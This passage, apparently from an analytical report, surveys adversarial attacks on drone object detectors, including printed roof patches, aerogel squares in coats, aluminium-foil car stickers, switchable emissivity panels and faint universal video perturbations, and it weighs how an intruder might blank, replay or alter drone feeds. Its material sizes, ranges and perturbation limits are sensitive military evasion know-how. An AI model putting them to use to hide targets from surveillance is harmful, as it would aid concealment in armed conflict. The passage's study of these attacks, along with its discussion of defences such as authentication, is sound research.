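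The simulated distances leave a larger gap. A car 4.5 metres long would span about 210 pixels at 15 metres and 80 pixels at 40 metres through the lens that Shrestha and colleagues simulated. The trucks in the column span 40 pixels. Success at 210 pixels does not show whether a pattern contains shapes that would vanish at 40.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Physical test | Pattern | Pictures used to design it | Result |
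|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Patch 1.2 m wide, on a Jeep or the ground | Satellite and aerial datasets, one set of desert drone pictures | No effect in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Decal on a model pickup's cargo bed | Simulated city, seven vehicles | No successes in 21 pictures |
| Du and colleagues | Roof sheet 1.2 m wide, or strips | Photographs of the same site | Scores at 20% to 75% of normal |
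| Liu and colleagues | Whole surface of a model car | Simulated streets | Success of 66% to 73% |

The RAND patch and the Australian roof sheet were almost the same width, but Hartnett and colleagues designed the patch as if it would be 48 metres wide, while Du and colleagues designed the sheet at its true size. Because the RAND patch was so sensitive to shrinking, this is probably the main reason the results differed. The RAND patch was also designed to increase every kind of error, while the roof sheet was designed only to lower the detector's confidence that a car was there.

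The targets and the demands on the pattern are the more likely reasons that the decal of Shrestha and colleagues did so little. Scale cannot explain it, because they matched the decal to the camera. Their stricter scoring cannot explain it either, because the decal lowered average confidence in their photographs by only 0.02, compared with about 0.6 in the examples from Du and colleagues. The decal had to work against a detector and a segmentation model, on several kinds of vehicle and from a range of heights, while looking like an ordinary printed design. Du and colleagues optimised against a single detector, with hundreds of pictures of the same place from a fixed height. The printed roof patch that worked in the *ARMOR* tests also came from pictures of a single street. Its numbers of training and test images exactly match those for the Australian side street, so it adds less independent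 evidence than a new site would.

Full-surface camouflage could use all 800 pixels on the column's trucks, more than ten times as many as the roof decal. But its tests used detectors trained on few overhead images, and the model cars were close enough to the camera to show far more detail than the drone would record.

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance remains uncertain. For the column, a pattern probably has the best chance on vehicles parked at a site the army has already photographed with its own drones from the enemy's likely height. The shapes would have to be several tens of centimetres across, and the army would need some idea of which detector the enemy uses. Moving trucks lose the benefit of a known background, and the drone's operator can change its height and angle to get a better look.

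## How do physical attacks on thermal infrared detectors work?

To fool a detector that uses the drone's thermal camera, an attacker has to change how much infrared radiation reaches the camera from each part of the target.

### What a thermal camera records

A thermal camera mostly records the radiation that surfaces give off because they are warm, whereas a colour camera records the light they reflect. The thermal camera turns this radiation into one grey level per pixel. It works in either the mid-wave band (3 to 5 micrometres) or the long-wave band (8 to 14 micrometres), and air is fairly transparent to both. A surface at 300 kelvin (27 °C) radiates most strongly near 10 micrometres, in the long-wave band. An exhaust pipe at 700 kelvin radiates most strongly near 4 micrometres, so hot engine parts stand out especially well in the mid-wave band.

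How bright a surface looks depends on its temperature and its emissivity, the fraction (from 0 to 1) of the ideal thermal radiation that it gives off at that temperature. An opaque surface with emissivity e also reflects a fraction 1 − e of the radiation from its surroundings. Approximately:

T_app^4 = e T^4 + (1 − e) T_bg^4

T is the surface's real temperature, T_app is its apparent temperature, and T_bg is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects, all in kelvin. The relation is approximate because the fourth power applies to the total radiation across all wavelengths, but a camera records only one band.

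If a surface at 300 kelvin has an emissivity of 0.95 and reflects surroundings at 270 kelvin, T_app^4 is 0.95 × 8.10 billion + 0.05 × 5.31 billion, or 7.96 billion, which gives an apparent temperature of about 299 kelvin. With an emissivity of 0.3, the sum is 6.15 billion and the apparent temperature is 280 kelvin. The lower emissivity makes the surface look 19 degrees colder at the same real temperature.

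For modest differences, the drop is roughly the change in emissivity times the gap between T and T_bg. If the surroundings are at 290 kelvin instead of 270, the same change lowers the apparent temperature by only about 6 degrees. If they are as warm as the surface, the change in emissivity has no effect.

Printed colour has little effect in these bands because inks and paints of different colours usually have similar, high emissivities. It matters more in sunlight. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CDUPatch* that a black surface absorbs about 90% of sunlight and a white one about 20%, so a printed board in the sun heats up unevenly and its pattern appears in the thermal image. They argue that the effect persists under cloud, but it must fade at night, when armies most need thermal cameras.

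### Ways to draw a thermal pattern

| Mechanism | What it can draw | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Heat sources, such as bulbs and heating films | Bright spots and lines | Needs power, and the heat spreads and blurs the edges |
| Cooling and warming pastes | Dark or bright blocks | Lasts for hours, and the edges are soft |
| Insulation, such as aerogel | Areas close to air temperature | Little contrast when the air is as warm as the target |
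| Low-emissivity film | Sharp-edged areas, usually dark | The shade depends on what the film reflects |
| Electrically tuned emissivity | A grid of cells that can change shade | Few cells, small contrast, and needs electronics |

The materials used in these attacks cannot reproduce the fine, many-coloured detail of a printed patch. The material largely determines the shade in the thermal image, so attackers mainly optimise the shape, position and angle of the pieces.

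The earliest method, from 2021, used a board of small light bulbs, and later work put carbon heaters in clothing. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) object that bulbs need a purpose-built circuit and add heat to a target that may be trying to hide its heat.

Pastes don't need a power supply. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a 2023 survey, describes wearable blocks with a hot region that appears warmer to the detector. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) optimises the position, angle, length and colour of such blocks in a black-box attack.

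The best-known insulation attack is *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022). Its designers compared cotton, polyester, two insulating tapes and aerogel, a very light and porous insulator. They stuck blocks of insulation onto the black cells of a pattern like a QR code. They preferred insulation to low-emissivity materials because thermal radiation is more sensitive to temperature than to emissivity. That is true for equal percentage changes, but emissivity can be changed by a much larger percentage. Insulation might cool a coat's outer surface by 10 degrees, about 3% of its absolute temperature, whereas aluminium film can cut a surface's emissivity by nearly 90%.

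Wei and colleagues replaced the QR code with a simple patch. Their program gives each pixel on the person a value between 0 and 1 for how much insulation covers it. It adjusts these values to lower the detector's highest confidence score, with penalties that push each value towards 0 or 1, limit the covered area and gather the covered pixels into a shape that someone can cut out. In digital tests, the patches hid 94% of people. Ordinary shapes, such as squares and triangles, hid 54% in optimised positions and nobody in random positions, while optimised shapes in random positions hid 60%.

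In physical tests, Wei and colleagues' patch hid a person facing the camera in 95% of frames at 4 metres and 77% at 6 metres. The patch took about half an hour to make.

Researchers have also simulated thermal effects that are harder to produce on purpose. *AirflowAttack* (2026) synthesises a pattern of warm-air turbulence as a universal perturbation against models that combine infrared remote-sensing images with text. An army has no obvious way to produce a chosen pattern of turbulence in the real air over a road.

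### Thirty-six squares inside a coat

The QR-code clothing looked strange, and seven people took 15 days to make it. In August 2026, members of the same team published a simpler design. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, hid 36 aerogel squares, each 6 centimetres wide and 6 millimetres thick, inside an ordinary sun-protection coat. The cold areas show through the fabric in a thermal picture, but from the outside the coat looks normal. They chose the layout as follows:

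1. Photograph clothing and a person with a thermal camera, and wrap the pictures around 3D models. The clothing has four versions, for day and night, indoors and outdoors.
2. Place 12 dark squares on the front of the coat, 12 on the back and 6 on each side.
3. Vary the squares' positions, angles and shade slightly at random. Render the wearer from a random direction, 2.5 to 5 metres away, and paste the result into a real thermal street scene.
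4. Run the detector, YOLOv9, and find the highest confidence score for the wearer.
5. Move and turn the squares to lower that score, with a penalty for bunching them together. Then repeat from step 3.

The optimiser adjusts only two coordinates and an angle for each of the 36 squares, 108 numbers in total. The main test used 100 videos of volunteers turning round 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The volunteers also wore an ordinary coat and, as a size-matched control, a coat with 36 squares at random positions.

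| Coat | Simulated success | Measured indoors | Measured outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Squares at random | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| Optimised squares | 86% | 80% | 77% |

Optimising the layout added about 54 percentage points to the effect of the same amount of aerogel. This is much stronger evidence than most studies of printed patterns provide. However, the detector reported people only when its confidence was at least 0.7, and the attack succeeds less often with a lower cut-off.

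In separate tests from 3 to 10 metres, with the wearer facing the camera, the success rate stayed above 78% up to 8 metres and then fell quickly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also warn that above about 30 °C the aerogel's temperature approaches the body's, so the pattern fades. They give no success rate for days that hot.

The attack also works less well when the pattern on the chest is partly covered. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, the success rate fell from 81% to 61%. A soldier's rifle, ammunition pouches or body armour could cover the same area.

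The layout did not transfer well to other detectors until the team optimised it against three together. In the physical tests, the coat designed for YOLOv9 alone fooled DINO, a detector the team had not used to design either coat, in 19% of cases, and the coat designed for three detectors fooled it in 57%. An army that doesn't know the enemy's detector would need the second kind of coat and should expect a success rate below the headline 80%.

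### Why more insulation can hide a person less well

Zhu, Huang and colleagues varied the amount of aerogel in simulation. Six squares hid the wearer in 22% of cases, 36 squares in 86%, and 60 squares slightly less often, in 84%. Enlarging the 36 squares to 12 centimetres wide, four times the standard area, lowered success more, to 78%. The team also cites its 2022 work, in which fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect.

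A likely reason is that a uniformly cold coat still shows a person's outline, along with a warm face and hands. Scattered squares break up the torso and its edges, which the detector uses to recognise a body. Other experiments suggest that the layout matters more than the amount of cold. In the digital tests for *AdvDyn*, an October 2026 attack on person detectors, an optimised pattern succeeded 41 percentage points more often than a plain black square of the same size.

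The result might be different for a human operator. A person with 36 dark squares on an otherwise warm body is still easy to recognise in a thermal image, whereas insulation that brings the whole body close to the background temperature makes the person look fainter. Zhu, Huang and colleagues did not test whether people watching the thermal video would miss the wearer.

### AdvDyn and patterns that change with the scene

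A pattern that works among bushes may fail in front of buildings. Chen, Zheng and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, tried to solve this in *AdvDyn* (2026) with a panel whose pattern can change. The panel is a six-by-four grid of cells, and applying up to 2.5 volts in either direction changes a cell's emissivity by up to 0.32 without heating or cooling it.

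The detector computes intermediate numbers, called internal features, from each part of the picture. The optimiser tries to make the features of the person resemble those of the background. It also forces every cell to be either fully dark or fully light, since the material cannot produce a smooth range of greys.

In simulation, the attack had a success rate of 81% on a public set of street pictures and 96% on the team's own pictures. For the physical tests, the team first made fixed patches from aluminium foil and insulating tape and then tested the switchable panel. The table gives the measured outdoor success rates.

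| Pattern designed for | Foil, in the field | Foil, in town | Panel, in the field | Panel, in town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 82% | 53% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Field | 91% | 31% | 82% | 42% |
| Town | 69% | 80% | 69% | 56% |

The abstract reports a success rate of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the rates near 91% come from fixed foil, and the panel never exceeded 82%. Choosing the right pattern for the scene raised the panel's success rate by about 14 percentage points, though it still failed almost half the time in town. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the percentages could have come from samples as small as 51 pictures in the field and 48 in town.

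The panel probably did worse than foil because its cells are larger and its contrast is weaker. The fixed patches used an eight-by-six grid. The panel's dark and light cells differed by only 2 to 3 degrees in apparent temperature. For an emissivity change of 0.32, the rule of thumb above implies the panel was 6 to 9 degrees warmer than the surroundings it reflected. The contrast would be greater on a cold night.

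Chen and colleagues present the panel as a way to improve survival on the battlefield. They took most of their measurements at 2 to 8 metres, and for distances beyond 15 metres they give example pictures but no success rate. Someone must also choose the panel's pattern, since automatic background sensing is still only planned. In digital tests, the fixed design fooled a newer detector, YOLOv8, in only 24% of cases.

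### Cold patches in a raincoat

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attack that uses cold patches, which stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours without power. A six-by-six grid of blocks covers part of the body. An optimiser selects which blocks to use and how far their edges curve, within limits that keep neighbouring blocks from colliding. It needs only the detector's confidence scores, so the attack is black-box. The search keeps 50 candidate layouts and, over ten rounds, moves each one towards the best layouts found so far.

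In simulation, the average success rate against nine detectors ranged from 53% to 78%, depending on the dataset. On street pictures from one public dataset, success rates for individual detectors ranged from 20% against DETR, which uses the transformer architecture, to 90% against Faster R-CNN, an older design. The physical test targeted only YOLOv3, with a success rate of 93% over 232 pictures taken from 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The rate fell from 100% at 6 metres to 85% at the longest distance.

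In simulation, the attack's success rate against the same detector was only 62% on the street pictures. Physical attacks rarely do better than their simulations, so the physical test was probably easier, perhaps because the wearer was close and clearly visible. The team did not photograph anyone wearing the same patches in a random layout, so it is unclear how much of the 93% came from the optimised layout and how much from simply putting cold patches on a person.

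Defensive training gives very different results in the two studies of cold patterns. In digital tests, Hu and colleagues cut their attack's success rate from 86% to 28% by retraining the detector on attacked pictures, or to 37% when they optimised the layout again afterwards. Zhu, Huang and colleagues reduced theirs by only 11 percentage points. One reason may be that Hu and colleagues used five attacked pictures for every ordinary one, while Zhu, Huang and colleagues used one for every nine. Zhu, Huang and colleagues kept the share low because a larger one reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than 10%. Hu and colleagues do not report the retrained detector's accuracy on ordinary pictures, so their defence may have lowered it too.

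### Foil on real cars

A vehicle gives the attacker more surface to work with than a coat, but its temperature is less even. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe their work in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* as the first thermal attack on real cars. Wei and colleagues had already hidden a vehicle in 93% of video frames, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues report that the earlier experiments used model cars.

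They built a 3D model of a Mercedes from thermal photographs taken with the engine running. They then used an optimiser to shape five 3D blobs, whose shadows became the outlines of stickers for the doors, roof, bonnet and rear. They cut the stickers from aluminium film 0.08 millimetres thick, which has an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the car's surface. Each sticker cost about 20 cents and took 13 minutes to make.

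The team filmed two real cars with the optimised stickers, with randomly shaped stickers and with no stickers, and took 3,688 pictures from the videos. A Faster R-CNN detector missed the cars in 91% of the pictures with optimised stickers, 6% of those with random stickers and less than 1% of those with no stickers. With the engine off for an hour, the optimised stickers still had an 88% success rate. The comparison with random stickers makes this the clearest physical evidence that optimised thermal patterns can work on vehicles.

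In a parallel test on 1:24 scale models, the detector missed the bare model in 19% of cases and the model with random stickers in 35%, far more often than with the real cars. A high attack success rate on a scale model is therefore weak evidence without a control.

The camera in the real-car tests stood on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high, and the simulation that produced the stickers covered distances of only 1 to 8 metres. The results therefore apply to situations like a self-driving car approaching a parked vehicle. They don't show what a drone would record from above, where the roof matters most.

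Foil on a truck's roof reflects the sky, which can look much colder than the ground to a thermal camera. If a clear sky has an effective temperature of 240 kelvin, foil with an emissivity of 0.1 on a roof at 300 kelvin appears to be about 248 kelvin, or −25 °C. The strong contrast could help confuse a detector, but a patch far colder than its surroundings would also draw an operator's attention. On the truck's sides, the same foil would mostly reflect the road and verges and look much warmer. A coat of mud would raise the foil's emissivity and could remove the pattern from the thermal image altogether.

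### Drones with both cameras

Some detectors combine colour and thermal images before producing a result, so an attacker may have to weaken both. Several teams have tried this with one material. Zhu, Huang and colleagues list earlier examples by Kim and others, such as clothes made with low-emissivity film, and one by Wei and others that uses a single cut-out shape both cameras can record.

*CDUPatch* instead relies on the sun heating some colours more than others. Long and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, printed boards with colour gradients and photographed them with visible-light and thermal cameras. They trained a small neural network to predict the thermal grey level from each printed colour. The optimiser could then adjust a single colour pattern and calculate its effect on both the visible and thermal images.

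Measuring real boards was better than relying on the paper's equation for surface temperature, which leaves out cooling by the air. At 25 °C, in sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, that equation would give a black board with an emissivity of 0.9 a temperature of about 112 °C. But the team took its training pictures under stable lighting, and the relation between colour and heat changes with the sun, the wind and the time of day.

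In the physical tests, the team put foam boards 1.2 metres wide on the roofs of real vehicles and filmed them with drones that carried both cameras. Three patterns remained effective from all sides of the vehicle, at distances from 10 or 20 metres to 90 or 100 metres. These are the longest distances in any thermal study discussed here, and the set-up is the closest to the truck column's problem.

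The published evidence for those distances is thin, though. Long and colleagues report the range over which each pattern worked, but not its success rate at each distance. At 1.3 milliradians per pixel, typical of a wide-angle thermal camera, a 1.2-metre board would be only about 9 pixels wide at 100 metres. Shrestha and colleagues' printed roof decals had almost stopped working at 23 to 28 pixels, although they used different patterns and target models.

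The paper also compares the optimised board with single-colour boards, which hid vehicles in 3% to 11% of cases. The optimised board hid them in 72% of cases in the visible band and 76% in the infrared. The caption describes these as real-world results, but elsewhere the paper reports the unrounded visible-band figure, 71.5%, as a digital result. The comparison is a useful control, but it is hard to tell what the team measured outdoors.

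Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, tried to make an attack on paired colour and thermal cameras less conspicuous. Their patch imitates rust, dried mud or camouflage. Their program also shifts the target sideways in the thermal picture, so that it no longer lines up with the colour picture and the detector cannot combine the two properly. They tested the attack only on existing datasets, not physically.

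An attacker could print the patch but would have little control over the shift. To create the shift, the program cuts the warm target out of the thermal image, fills the hole with invented background and pastes the target back up to 12, 24 or 48 pixels away, depending on its size. The team says this represents the mismatch that occurs when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. But the cameras determine that mismatch, and the truck's crew can influence it only by driving faster. At the drone's 0.2 metres per pixel, a 12-pixel shift is 2.4 metres. For a truck travelling at 10 metres per second, the cameras would have to record about a quarter of a second apart.

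The shift also accounts for much of the attack's success. Against COMO, a detector built to combine the two pictures, the camouflaged patch succeeded in 44% of cases without the shift and 60% with it. A change to the optimisation raised the final rate to 64%. For a physical attacker, the relevant figure is therefore the 44% without the shift, which is lower than the 55% that the older and more conspicuous *CDUPatch* scored in the same comparison.

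### From a few metres to a battlefield

The coat's 6-centimetre squares show how range limits thermal attacks. Each pixel of the camera used for the coat study's street pictures covers about 1.3 millimetres for every metre of distance. At 8 metres, a square is about 6 pixels wide. At about 46 metres, it fills a single pixel, while the wearer is still nearly 30 pixels tall. Beyond that, neighbouring squares and gaps blend into intermediate greys, and the layout that provided most of the protection disappears.

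As with printed patterns, the range depends on the lens. A telephoto lens with a tenth of the angle per pixel would move the one-pixel point out to about 460 metres. This would preserve the attacker's pattern at longer range, but it would also give the detector and the operator a sharper picture of the person. For the truck column, the pieces of a thermal pattern would have to be as large as the shapes in a printed one. Low-emissivity film seems the most practical material because it is thin and cheap and needs no power.

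Nobody has shown that such a pattern works under those conditions. None of these studies used a military vehicle or included a physical test at hundreds of metres. The one physical test with drones and paired cameras gives no success rates by distance. The detectors were mostly trained on civilian street scenes or aerial pictures of ordinary traffic, while a military detector might also be trained to recognise hot exhausts, tracks and gun barrels.

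The mid-wave band is another gap. The AdvDyn panel works only in the long-wave band, which its designers list as a limitation. A material's emissivity can differ between the two bands, so foil or a panel that works against a camera in one band needs a separate test in the other. TNO has attacked detectors that use mid-wave video, but it altered the video digitally and did not change the target.

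## When is a small digital perturbation a realistic attack?

TNO's attack on mid-wave video follows the norm-bounded threat model closely, because it adds a faint pattern to the whole frame after the camera has recorded it. For the drone watching the truck column, only an intruder somewhere between the camera and the detector could do this. Even that intruder has a reason to keep the change small only if all of these conditions hold:

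- The intruder can alter the pictures before they reach the detector, for as long as the trucks are in view.
- A person, or a program that checks the pictures, also sees them and would notice a large change.
- The intruder gains more from staying undetected than from a stronger attack that someone would soon discover.

If nobody looks at the pictures, the intruder can change them by any amount. If the trucks need only one undisturbed hour, it may not matter if somebody discovers the attack afterwards.

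### Pictures that pass between two services

Hartnett and colleagues, who ran the desert test of printed patches, doubted that small digital changes are a practical attack. An intruder on the network that hosts a detector can probably do far more damage in other ways than by adjusting pixels. The researchers consider an attack contrived if the attacker has an easier or more effective one available.

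In a footnote, they described an arrangement that makes the attack more realistic, in which one service collects the images and another processes them, as when an army runs its own detector on pictures bought from a satellite company. An attacker who can reach the pictures only in transit has no control over either service's computers, which rules out most of the more destructive options. The attacker can still blank, replay or replace the pictures.

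### One overlay for nine vehicles

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) tested whether one faint pattern could hide military vehicles regardless of their type, distance and direction. They used public videos of nine vehicles, from a T-72 tank to a pickup truck, each driving round a circle 100 metres across and filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. The videos were shot in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and night, and they trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of the three sets.

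The attack is a version of PGD that optimises a single pattern over many training frames. At each step, the program changes the pattern to bring the detector's output closer to one with no vehicles. The team then added the finished pattern to every frame of the test videos.

To choose the limit, the team tried values from 4/255 to 11/255 on the daytime infrared videos.

| Limit | mAP | Recall |
|---|---|---|
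| No pattern | 0.59 | 70% |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 72% |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 11/255 | 0.00 | 2% |

With the perturbation limited to 4/255, the detector still found as many vehicles as before, but at 8/255 it found almost none. The team chose 8/255 because, when they looked at the images themselves, the pattern became easier to see from 9/255 upwards. They warn that trained operators might notice it even at 8/255.

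A pattern computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced the average mAP at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. A pattern computed from two vehicles reduced the average mAP for the other seven from 0.62 to 0.02. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% in both tests, but the detailed results support this only for the other vehicles, where the median is 97%. For the other distances, the median is 90% and the mean 89%.

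The team also tried two control patterns with the same limit. Random noise reduced mAP by less than 1%, and shuffling the values of the optimised pattern reduced mAP by 16%. The optimised arrangement therefore caused most of the original pattern's reduction in mAP.

The results at the longest distances are weak evidence because the detector hardly worked there even without the attack. At 4,500 metres its mAP was 0.10 before the attack, so a 100% reduction means little. The result at 1,000 metres is stronger evidence, since mAP fell from 0.86 to 0.09.

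### How much must the attacker know?

Van Lier and colleagues assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, which they call a worst case. The attacker needs the model only to compute the pattern, and can then apply it with just access to the detector's input. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely to succeed against a well-protected military system, but potentially severe if it does.

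They also applied each pattern to the other two sets of videos. The table gives the average reduction in mAP.

| Pattern computed for | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The patterns mostly failed to transfer. Because each set of videos had its own detector, the experiment doesn't show whether the change of pictures or the change of model caused this. Either way, an intruder who wants to hide trucks day and night would need the right pattern for each detector. Even the matching pattern was less effective in visible light, where the detector's average precision for one armoured personnel carrier was still 0.41.

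A RAND experiment suggests that an attacker's lack of knowledge about the model matters much less. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) attacked a small classifier that labelled 73% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8% using the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who lacked the training data and guessed the model's design wrongly still cut it to 18%.

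The RAND attacker, however, had the advantage of computing a new change for every picture, and their substitute training pictures may also have closely resembled the originals, as Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge. An enemy's thermal videos of its own vehicles are harder to imitate. The TNO results are therefore probably the better guide for a military detector, although they come from only three models of the same design.

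Van Lier and colleagues did not test newer detectors or detectors that use several frames at once. They also note that the attack does not apply to software that finds moving objects without deep learning. Such software could still detect the trucks while they are moving.

More recent studies have attacked other video systems with universal patterns. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* concentrates the pattern in the background, because changes that follow moving objects flicker and are easier to see. It computes the pattern from the frames of the clip under attack, which suits a recording better than a live feed. *TrackFlood* (2026) tests its patterns on driving videos that were not used to compute them, with recent detectors such as YOLO26. The attack is meant to slow down object-tracking software by flooding it with detections. The paper calls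 a fixed pattern "more operationally realistic but generally weaker" than a new change for every frame.

### What else could the same intruder do?

An intruder who can add a faint pattern to the drone's video can usually make larger changes too.

| Use of the access | Knowledge of the detector | What the operator sees | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank the picture | None | Nothing | The missing picture, at once |
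| Replay old video | None | An empty road | A wrong shadow, clock or position, or another sensor |
| Edit the trucks out | Little or none | An empty road | Editing errors, or another sensor |
| Add a small perturbation | Detailed | The road with the trucks on it | A person who spots the trucks, or a check for tampering |

Blanking the picture is simple and works against any detector, but the operator will notice and may send another drone. A replay can fool both the operator and the detector. It is more convincing with a fixed camera than with a drone, whose operator expects the picture to change when they steer. Editing the trucks out also fools both, but the intruder has to fill in a believable road behind every truck in every frame.

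A small perturbation leaves the trucks in plain view, but the attacker can use the same pattern in every frame, and the picture still changes with the drone's movements and the weather. A casual comparison with another camera won't reveal the perturbation either, since both show the same scene.

Crude interference can be both simpler and more effective than an adversarial perturbation. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues also attacked software that processes speech. They had full knowledge of the software and direct access to the digital signal, but their adversarial noise still did less damage than ordinary static.

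An intruder who has also reached the computer that runs the detector doesn't need to alter the video. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI component are then often more practical than gradient-based ones. An intruder could change the model's parameters, slow the system down or flood it with false detections. Smith and Ingram, who work at the US government's Sandia laboratories, base their argument on earlier literature and their own experience, and did not measure how much effort each kind of attack takes.

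### When does subtlety pay?

Staying undetected matters most to an attacker who wants to use the same access many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one column drives past the drone every night. A small perturbation has an 80% chance of hiding each column, and somebody has a 5% chance of discovering the attack each night. On average, somebody discovers the attack on the 20th night, after it has hidden about 16 columns. Blanking the picture is certain to hide the first column, but the drone's owner starts looking for the intruder that same night. For a single column, blanking is the better choice, unless the missing picture brings another drone.

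Discovery hurts the attacker because the defender can retrain the detector on the pattern. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender discovers it. They add that missed targets are hard to notice, so the time to discovery depends on luck and on how often people check the system's output.

The operator also matters in fewer cases than the usual argument for imperceptible changes implies. As with painted trucks, the operator's effect depends on which pictures he or she looks at. Keeping the change small gains the intruder little if the operator searches every frame or sees only what the detector flags. It helps most when people look at the video often enough to notice that something is wrong with it but not closely enough to find the trucks, as when an operator glances at several screens and relies on the detector for the search.

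The detector's output can reveal an attack even when the pattern is invisible. The TNO attack removes every detection, so a detector that normally reports civilian cars would report nothing on a busy road. Van Lier and colleagues suggest attacks on selected types of object as a next step. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) raises the same problem for software that recognises actions in live video. The attacker doesn't know what the camera will show next and so needs a universal pattern, but that pattern may also cause errors in clips the attacker wanted to leave alone.

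### Intercepted feeds and altered footage

In the best-known compromise of military video, militants watched the footage but did not alter it. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iraqi militants had watched live video from US Predator drones using software that cost as little as $25.95, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. The link was unprotected. A senior defence official quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* said there was no evidence that the militants could jam the signals or take control of the aircraft. The Christian Science Monitor's *SkyGrabber* reported that military officials also said the militants could not disrupt the video.

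The militants could therefore learn what the drones were watching, but nothing suggests they could change what the Americans saw. According to *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009), senior officers had reportedly dismissed the risk of interception in 2004. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a post on a Columbia University computer science site, suggests three reasons for the lack of encryption: the difficulty of encrypting video when the aircraft was designed, the work of managing keys, and cost.

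Interception of drone video is now routine in Ukraine. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops deploy Chuika 3.0 detector to intercept FPV drone feeds* (2025) describes a portable detector with a range of up to 4 kilometres that shows its user the live video an enemy drone is sending to its pilot, if the signal is analogue. Intercepted video can also reveal how a system works. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian recording of a Ukrainian drone locking on to its target and continuing after it lost its signal. A recording like that could help an attacker understand a target-detection model, but it would not provide the model's parameters.

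Reports of altered live feeds are much rarer. The Russian site www1.ru (2024), relaying a Telegram channel, reported that Russian troops had tested a prototype that replaced the pilot's picture with other footage, such as Barack Obama dancing, and that five drones came down in the test. The source is weak, and the reported footage was obviously fake. The attackers had no reason to make it subtle, because a pilot who cannot see where the drone is going loses it whether or not they notice the trick.

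There is much better evidence of altered recordings. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research organisation, counted at least 35 suspected cases between June and August 2026. The videos typically show real settlements with Russian soldiers and flags added by an AI video generator. Commercial detection software rated at least ten of them as altered with high confidence. Katola (2026) reports in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that ISW also considers a November clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka to be doctored.

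ISW thinks some units may be trying to convince their own commanders that they have met their deadlines. Such false claims can affect operations. According to a source in a Financial Times report, summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), commanders then issue new orders on the assumption that troops hold ground they have already left.

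These videos change what people see, so making them takes no knowledge of a detector. The people who altered them seem to have used their own side's footage, so they did not have to break into anyone's link. None of these cases involved a small perturbation aimed at a detector, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, for the same reasons that incident databases can miss subtle attacks.

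### What encryption, authentication and compression can do

Encryption scrambles video so that only someone with the key can watch it. Used properly, it would have kept the militants from watching the Predators' video in 2009, but it does not always reveal whether someone has changed the data in transit.

Authentication lets the receiver detect altered video. The sender computes a short code from the video data and a secret key, and the receiver checks that the code matches. If even one bit has changed, the check almost certainly fails. An intruder on the link therefore gains nothing by keeping the change small, because a change of one grey level is as easy to detect as a completely different picture. If the code also covers the time or the frame number, the receiver can also detect replays.

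Authentication protects the video only from when the sender computes the code until the receiver checks it. Someone could still alter the picture inside the camera before the code is computed, or on the detector's computer after the check. In the arrangement with two services, if the collecting service crops or compresses a picture, the original code no longer matches and the service has to issue a new one. The army then has to trust every computer that legitimately changes the pictures. A code also wouldn't expose a unit that fakes its own footage and sends it with a valid key.

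The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) accordingly calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks on the Air Force's AI systems. Cyber defence helps against attacks through the network, but not against physical ones such as paint applied to an object.

Compression gives weaker protection. To save space, video compression rounds off the numbers that describe fine detail. If it rounds such a number to the nearest multiple of 40, adding 8 changes the result only about one time in five. Much of a faint pattern may therefore disappear if the attacker adds it before compression. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues saw something similar with sound when they played an adversarial recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. The noise picked up along the way made the attack fail. But an attacker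 can try to design the pattern to survive compression, or avoid the problem by adding it after decompression. The TNO tests did not measure how well the overlay survives lossy compression.

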